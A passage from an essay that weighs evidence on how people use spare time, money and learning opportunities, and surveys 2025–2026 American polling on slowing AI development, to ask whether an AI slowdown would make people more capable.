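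No trial yet covers years of use. The randomized experiments described here lasted minutes or hours, and the longest follow-up among them was 45 days. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found a particular need for long-term studies of adults and professionals. Time (2026) points out that companies release new AI systems faster than researchers can study them. Several of these experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that people had to question step by step. AI agents now finish whole projects from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using them.

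A slowdown in frontier AI would not by itself remove these effects, because people would keep the tools they have, and much weaker ones have already produced them. But a slowdown would make long trials more useful. If models stayed about the same for ten years, researchers could follow children through school with and without AI, and the results would still apply to the AI in use when the trial ended.

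## What people do with spare time, money and chances to learn

Some people have gained time or money, or had the chance to take a course, and could have used it to become more capable. What they did is better evidence of how people would use ten extra years than a choice between two decks of cards.

### A forecast from 1930

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1% a year. He expected that people could then meet their material needs with little work. He thought most of them would still want some work out of habit, and suggested sharing it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

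The prospect also worried him, because he thought people had been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy. He thought most of the rich of his day had failed "disastrously" at a life of leisure, though he hoped everyone else would do better with experience. He expected people to be unhappy without enough to do, which is nearly the opposite of the doubt about ease.

Keynes was about right about how much incomes would rise but wrong about how far working hours would fall. His biographer Robert Skidelsky wrote in *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2012) that people in developed countries were about as rich as Keynes had expected but still worked 40 hours a week on average, and that hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employed Americans averaged 5.02 hours of work a day in 2025, counting weekends and holidays, which comes to about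 35 hours a week.

Skidelsky argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains, so other workers never had the choice that Keynes imagined. People may also have preferred to buy more than to work less. Keynes thought that the desire to be better off than one's neighbors might have no limit.

Free time grew in youth and old age, as people stayed in school longer and lived longer after they retired. In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over, including students and retired people, averaged only 21 hours of paid work a week.

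### How people spend free hours

For the 2025 *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked about 6,100 people what they had done the day before. On average, people watched television for 2.6 hours, which was half of their leisure time. They spent another 37 minutes on games and computer use for fun, up from 25 minutes in 2015. Sport, exercise and other recreation took 20 minutes, and fewer than one in four people did any on a given day. People read for 16 minutes and spent 26 minutes on education, though young people did most of the studying.

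| Age | Work | Education | Leisure and sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 43 min | 3 h 27 min | 5 h 40 min |
| 25–34 | 4 h 35 min | 25 min | 4 h 30 min |
| 35–44 | 4 h 50 min | 5 min | 3 h 53 min |
| 45–54 | 4 h 42 min | 2 min | 4 h 18 min |
| 55–64 | 3 h 50 min | 2 min | 5 h 13 min |
| 65–74 | 1 h 8 min | 2 min | 6 h 54 min |

The survey records only a person's main activity at each moment, and it counts on-the-job training as work. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn, but Americans' use of time normally varies little with the season.

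People aged 65 to 74 already work fewer hours than Keynes proposed, averaging eight a week. They spend 2.7 fewer hours a day on work than people ten years younger, and leisure accounts for 1.7 hours of that difference, or about 63%. They also spend half an hour more a day on housework, cooking and gardening, and 11 minutes more on volunteering, civic duties and religion. They spend no more time on education.

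This comparison is between different people, so it may not show exactly what happens when someone retires. Poor health keeps some older people from studying, and a 70-year-old has few working years left in which a qualification could raise their earnings. But lack of free time can hardly explain why people with almost seven hours of leisure a day study for two minutes.

Leisure can also become more attractive. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more since 2004 than those of older men. These men had also shifted their leisure toward video games and recreational computing. To test whether better games were drawing them away from work, the researchers first estimated how people's use of leisure changes when they have more of it. To use invented numbers, men might normally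 play 20% more when their leisure grows by 10%. If they play 50% more for the same increase, something besides the extra leisure must have changed, and the researchers infer that the games have improved.

In the 2017 version of the paper, they estimated that such improvements explained about half of the increase in young men's leisure. Better games alone would have cut young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3%, or 38 to 79% of the difference between the fall in their hours and the smaller fall in older men's. The estimate depends on the model, and a lack of good jobs could also have left young men with more time to play. Still, the same thing could happen during a slowdown, because limits on frontier models would not stop game studios and video platforms from making their products more entertaining. Each year, people would be more tempted to play or watch instead of studying.

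### Money without conditions

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest American trial of its kind, which tested what people do with a regular income they don't have to earn. Sam Altman was one of the funders. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people with low incomes, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and the larger payment raised the average household's income by 40%.

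Compared with the $50 group, people who received $1,000 worked between one and two hours less a week. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, and they earned about $1,800 less a year. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Participants recorded whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute intervals. According to these diaries, the $1,000 group spent the extra time mostly on leisure, and some of it on travel and other activities. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on exercise, childcare, looking for work or self-improvement.

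The money had no significant effect on education overall. Participants who were in their twenties at the start seem to have completed somewhat more education after high school, but the difference could be due to chance. Older participants completed slightly less, if anything. The $1,000 group became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but was not significantly more likely to start one. The examples participants gave were small, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for an apartment block.

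This is the most direct evidence for the doubt about ease, but the trial gave people much more money than time. A reduction of 1.3 hours a week adds up to about 200 hours over three years, or five weeks of full-time study, which is too little to earn a degree. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents in the $1,000 group also invested in their children, spending more on them and supervising them more closely.

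Such payments don't always reduce work either. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized American trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But only four trials gave the money to at least 500 people, so most of the individual results are imprecise.

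In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of a prize but won different amounts, so luck alone decided who became richer. Winners reduced their earnings by about 1.1% of the prize each year, mostly by working fewer hours, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. Someone who won $140,000 earned about $1,500 less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings.

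Americans reacted more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to compare lottery winners' earnings before and after the win. Households cut their yearly earnings by about 2.3% of the prize, or about $3,200 for a prize of $140,000. The figure was 3.1% among the quarter of households with the highest incomes and 1.3% among the quarter with the lowest. Golosov and colleagues also spread the winnings over the years in which households would use them, and found that an extra dollar of this income reduced earnings by about 50 cents.

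Tax records can't show what lottery winners did with their free time, but Cesarini and colleagues found that winners in Sweden were no more likely than other players to change employer, industry or occupation, and that they earned less from self-employment. If many had used the money to retrain for a different career, some of these numbers should have risen.

### Chances to learn

The latest survey of adult learning by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, dates from 2023. *Trends in adult learning* reports that about 40% of adults take part in some kind of learning each year, ranging from 13% in Korea to 58% in Finland and Norway. In most countries, the share has stagnated or fallen over the past decade.

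Most of this learning is brief. Of the job-related activities outside formal education, 42% lasted a day or less and another 40% no more than a week. Health and safety training was the most common kind. Only 8% of adults were working toward a formal qualification.

The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* reports that about half of adults had neither taken part in job-related learning nor wanted to. A quarter had wanted to learn, or to learn more, but something had stopped them. Of this quarter, 48% named a lack of time because of work or family as the main obstacle, 14% named not finding suitable training, and 13% named the cost.

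These answers allow a rough estimate of what extra time would do. Eleven percent of adults had no training but wanted some. If lack of time was the obstacle for 48% of them, removing it would raise participation in job-related learning from 40% to about 45%. Removing every obstacle would raise it to 51%. This estimate treats people's wishes as fixed, but they could change. The OECD warns against treating lack of interest as laziness. Adults may have stopped wanting to learn because they did badly at school or see only courses that have little to do with available jobs.

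Extra time might also widen the gap between people. Adults with more education, skills and income already train more. Those with a university-level education were also more likely than those who had not finished secondary school to say something had kept them from learning (30% compared with 15%), so they would probably use new opportunities soonest.

Online courses remove much of the cost and let people study whenever they like. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) examined 12.7 million registrations for free courses from Harvard and MIT. About half of registrants never opened the course. In 2017–18 about 3% of all registrants finished, down from nearly 6% three years earlier. These figures exaggerate the failure, because registering is free and many people only want to look around. Of the people who had paid to have their results certified, 46% finished. The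 fee attracts more determined students and may also make people try harder to finish.

Payment did much less to get members of three American health clubs to attend. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that people who chose a monthly contract for more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. In a small survey, health club members expected to go more than nine times in the coming month. People with monthly contracts who eventually canceled did so, on average, more than two full months after their last visit.

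These people wanted to exercise, or at least to become people who exercise, and had spent their own money on it, but they had trouble following through. Someone who relied only on their stated intentions would have predicted twice as many visits as they made.

### When people do make the effort

Some training programs get quite different results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that train low-paid workers for particular industries, such as health care or information technology. Some programs raised earnings by more than 10% and others by more than 30%, and the gains lasted. Participants gained mainly by moving into better-paid work rather than by being more likely to have a job.

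One of these programs, Year Up, gives young adults about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a company. Participants receive a small allowance and help from staff when something goes wrong. They also have a timetable, classmates and an employer waiting, while adults who sign up for a free online course usually have none of these. However, the programs accept only applicants who seem motivated and have the basic skills. The trials are good evidence that the training works for such people, but they can't show how many others would complete it.

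The rise of schooling involved far more people. In 1910 about 9% of young Americans graduated from high school, and by 1940 about half did. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz calculated that compulsory schooling laws explained only a small part of the rise in enrollment during those years. Towns built free local schools, and a growing number of office and skilled manual jobs paid well for what the schools taught. The share of American adults with a bachelor's degree has grown from about 5% in 1940 to nearly 40%.

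The spread of schooling shows that people don't always take the easier option, since each extra year takes hundreds of hours of work. An extra year also seems to raise IQ scores, so schooling is probably the best example of a whole population becoming more capable. But it took generations, and most of the students were young people whose parents and governments paid for them. Between 1910 and 1940 the high school graduation rate rose by an average of about 14 percentage points a decade, and hardly any of that came from adults studying in their spare time.

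### Four explanations and four forecasts

A preference for ease would explain why people of almost every age spend their free hours watching television, and why people with a guaranteed income chose leisure over study. If it is the main cause, most people would use a slowdown much as retired Americans use their days. Free courses and more free time would do little to change this. Governments would have to make learning more rewarding, as small payments did in the laboratory. But a preference for ease can't explain why the high school graduates of 1940 studied so much more than their parents, since they had presumably inherited much the same preference.

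People who want to train but don't most often say they lack time or money. If they are right, shorter working hours or grants should lead them to learn more. In the guaranteed income trial, $36,000 over three years had no clear effect on whether people earned degrees. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, though people with low incomes may have had more urgent uses for the money.

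If this explanation is right, slowing AI would give people more years but wouldn't shorten their working week. Someone who works 35 hours a week would still do so during a ten-year delay. If AI would otherwise have taken over part of the job, the delay might even leave that person with less free time. Governments would therefore have to combine the slowdown with study leave, childcare or shorter hours, or people would learn no more than they do now.

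For most adults, a short course may not raise earnings enough to be worth the effort. That would explain why people study hard for a qualification that leads to a job, but not at 70 or for a course that no employer values. The OECD found that adults who train earn about 7% more than similar adults who don't. Part of that gap probably exists because ambitious people train more, so training itself may raise earnings by less.

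This explanation gives the most hopeful forecast, because a slowdown would itself change the returns. Suppose that a course costs $10,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a person's pay by $2,000 a year. If AI makes the skill worthless after N years, the net gain, ignoring interest, is

2,000 × N − 10,000 dollars.

The student loses $4,000 if AI overtakes the skill three years after the course, but gains $16,000 if a delay extends that to thirteen years. The doubt about ease rests on the assumption that a slowdown would leave the rewards for effort much as they are. That is probably wrong for skills that earn money, but closer to the truth for skills that nobody pays for, such as understanding AI well enough to vote wisely on it.

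The health club evidence best fits the explanation that people have trouble carrying out their own plans. Economists often describe this as present bias, an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. Suppose an evening of study takes 6 points of effort and brings 10 points of benefit later, and a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Studying tonight is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the person watches television. Studying tomorrow seems worth (10 − 6) / 2 = 2, so the person plans to do it. The next day, the same calculation leads the person to put it off again.

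If this is the main problem, many people would enroll in courses at the start of a slowdown and later drop out. Reminders and planning exercises would probably not be enough to prevent this. René Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) tested planning exercises with about 250,000 online students, who became more active in the first few weeks but were no more likely to finish. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programs on 61,000 members of a gym chain. Nearly half of the programs increased visits while they ran, but only 8% of the 54 had a measurable effect afterward. People would need something that keeps working for years, such as scheduled classes, deadlines and a teacher who notices when they are absent.

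All four causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary from person to person. The contrast between free online courses and industry training suggests that returns and structure matter a lot, at least for people who already want to learn. Among the half of adults who don't, a preference for ease is hard to distinguish from a low opinion of the available courses, because either would keep people from taking them.

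None of these studies covered people who expected AI to overtake them. The Swedish data end in 2010 and the American lottery data in 2016, and the guaranteed income trial was two thirds over before ChatGPT appeared. People who see AI approaching their own level might study more urgently than the participants did, or might decide that studying is no longer worthwhile.

A delay with a known end date could produce both reactions in turn. If everyone expected AI to take over accounting in 2040, a young person would have good reason to start training as an accountant in 2027 but little reason to in 2037. The $10,000 course in the example needs five years to pay for itself, so anyone who finished it after 2035 would lose money.

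## What people say about slowing AI, and how they use it

Lottery winners and health club members showed some of their preferences by what they did. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more slowly, although most of them also use it.

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said companies should not develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or should never develop it. The institute put support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development at 5%.

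The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), are less lopsided. The 64% consists of 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. The 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". Including those who would leave it to normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo, raises the 5% to 16%.

People could also support several policies at once. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both, although a company can't do both at the same time. Everyone had just read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and only about half had often thought about AI's long-term effects, so some answers may reflect the description more than a settled opinion.

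### Polls after the summer of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had hacked real organizations and AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered US adults four courses for American AI companies and let them choose one:

- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated.
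- 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose.
- 14% wanted them to keep the current pace.
- 5% wanted them to go faster.

More than three quarters therefore wanted AI development to slow, but only 30% wanted it to stop. That month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. More than two thirds supported it, according to Common Dreams. Many people seem willing to accept a pause if a pollster proposes one, but prefer a milder option when they are given one.

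In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published on 8 October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The summer's hacking incidents did not visibly change the total, since 63% had already said "too quickly" in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison is rough because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose.

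Opposition to superintelligence in particular had also changed little. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette surveyed at the end of September opposed companies building it. All these polls surveyed Americans, so they don't measure what people in China or Europe want.

### China, cures and jobs

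Answers about China depend heavily on the question. The table compares the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls with a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by TechNet, a trade group for technology companies.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | Whether it concerns them that other countries are moving faster on AI, potentially threatening US security | 69% concerned |
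| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether it is important to keep competing with China on AI | 69% important |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US "to be the world's leader" in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | How important competing with China should be for the government's AI policy | Just under half extremely or very |
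| Fox News, December 2025 | Whether to develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

Most people care about competing with China when asked about it alone, but a large majority prefer caution when they must choose between the two. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race. Opinion was similar in 2023, when a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, tested five versions of the argument that superintelligence is better in American hands than in Chinese hands. Most people rejected each version (Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*).

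Some surveys, however, don't make people choose between slowing AI and staying ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September. The most common view was that AI should slow down but not stop, and most people also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows too, or if the American lead is big enough that the United States can give up some of it, as ChinaTalk estimates it is. Politicians can truthfully quote either finding until a poll makes people choose between them.

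In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI (roughly AGI), while 60% said the same of competing with other countries. Only 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. This is the main benefit in Bostrom's models.

But respondents rated benefits and risks separately. Possible human extinction was rated a good reason not to develop superhuman AI by 66% and a bad reason by 23%, which suggests that some misread the question. Pollsters would learn more by asking how many years people would wait for a cure in return for a given reduction in risk.

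People are more pessimistic when asked about jobs. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of US jobs, 65% expected a decrease. In the September survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, but more workers thought AI would make their own work easier than thought it would make it harder. Some people who want a slowdown may mainly want to protect jobs, and a tax on automation would do more to protect them than limits on training new models.

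Few voters put AI first. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day in November, about 4 in 10 said the economy was the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Voters who care about AI may not know whom to support, since about 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on it. People react more strongly to drawbacks near where they live. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

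### How customers help pay for the race

Americans are using AI more, though their opinions of it have worsened. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

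More than a billion people worldwide use AI. According to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

This revenue supports the race by paying for computing power, and its growth persuades investors to pay for more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade. At that rate it would grow almost a hundredfold in five years, which investors would probably not finance if customers were losing interest.

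Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. Covering that with $20-a-month subscriptions would take 2.7 billion subscribers, so most of the money has to come from businesses, advertising and investors rather than from individuals who subscribe for convenience. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest withdraws $240 a year, which is far too little to slow AI development.

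A slowdown at the frontier would not make AI less convenient. Genewein and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, even if companies trained no better models, a task that costs $10 today would cost about a cent in five years, unless governments also restricted improvements in chips and algorithms.

### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

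Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments, but worries deeply about its effects on children and wants the government to regulate it. These positions are consistent, because a teacher who stopped using AI on her own would have more work and protect very few children.

Competition can add to the pressure to use AI. A student may fall behind without it if classmates hand in essays that AI has polished, and so may a worker whose colleagues use it to finish reports in half the time. Once everyone uses AI, it no longer gives anyone an advantage, but people still can't easily stop.

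Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a similar situation with social media. They asked US college students to put a price on four weeks of access to TikTok or Instagram, in experiments with real money at stake. Students gave a price for leaving while their network stayed as it was, another for leaving when the network had shrunk, and another for their whole campus leaving together. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average answers for TikTok:

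- With their current network in place, students wanted $55 to give up access.
- With a smaller network, they wanted $39.
- If the whole campus left, users needed no compensation and would pay $24 to make it happen. Including students who didn't use TikTok, the average was $43.

These prices can be arranged in a table, like the payoffs in a race between two companies. The table sets the value of being the only one to leave at zero and treats the smaller network as if everyone else on campus had left.

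| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| This student stays | $55 | $118 |
| This student leaves | $0 | $79 |

Staying together is worth $79 to each student. Leaving together is worth $24 more, and staying after the others have left is worth another $39 on top of that. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so asking for volunteers to leave would fail, even among students who would gladly vote for everyone to leave.

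Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the platforms' existence made about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users worse off, so about 40% and 54% were not in a trap. The participants were students, who gain more than most people from using the same platforms as their classmates, so the results may not hold for older users.

### How far the trap extends to AI

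Two quantities decide whether a product is a trap for someone. Let V be the payment the person would need to give it up alone, and H the harm that other people's use does to a person without it. The person would prefer that nobody had the product if

H > V.

For TikTok, V was $55 and H was $79. AI is different because much of its value does not depend on other users. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office gets the same help whether or not the neighbors use chatbots, and isn't harmed if they do. In this case V is large and H is close to zero, so there is no trap. H is larger where people compete, as in job applications or exams graded on a curve, and for anyone who believes that the race itself is dangerous.

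People would also keep today's AI during a slowdown, so V would be only the value of getting the next model sooner, and H the extra harm that model might do. Someone could refuse to give up AI at any price and still vote to delay its successor. Researchers could test whether AI is a collective trap by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a term if no one else did, and how much if the whole class did. Until someone does this, the idea is a plausible analogy for some uses of AI.

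### What people would give up

What people say about slowing AI conflicts less with how they use it than it seems to. A subscriber is making a personal choice about today's AI, while people polled about pacing are judging a rule that would apply to every company and mostly affect future models. Use is also an imperfect guide to what people want, since participants in experiments often used AI even when it saved them no time.

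Support for a slowdown could still fall as more people rely on AI, if dependence makes them more tolerant of it. In the 2025 poll, 42% of the people who accepted superhuman AI under current conditions used AI every day, and daily users were among the groups most open to unrestricted development. But a fall is not inevitable. Gallup (2026) notes that young adults have become more negative about AI even as they adopt it, and in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, even heavy users leaned negative.

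The polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept a rule that slows every AI company, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the drawbacks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A slowdown is hardly a sacrifice, though, for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept higher prices, smaller retirement savings or a treatment that arrives years later.

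Wanting AI to slow down also doesn't mean wanting time to study. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI "can make people lazy" by sparing them research, but that its speed didn't really bother her. A pollster could ask people how they would spend a slowdown, but their answers would probably be too optimistic. The health club members went only about half as often as they expected. If 40% of adults told a pollster they would use a slowdown to learn, about 20% would do so at the same ratio.
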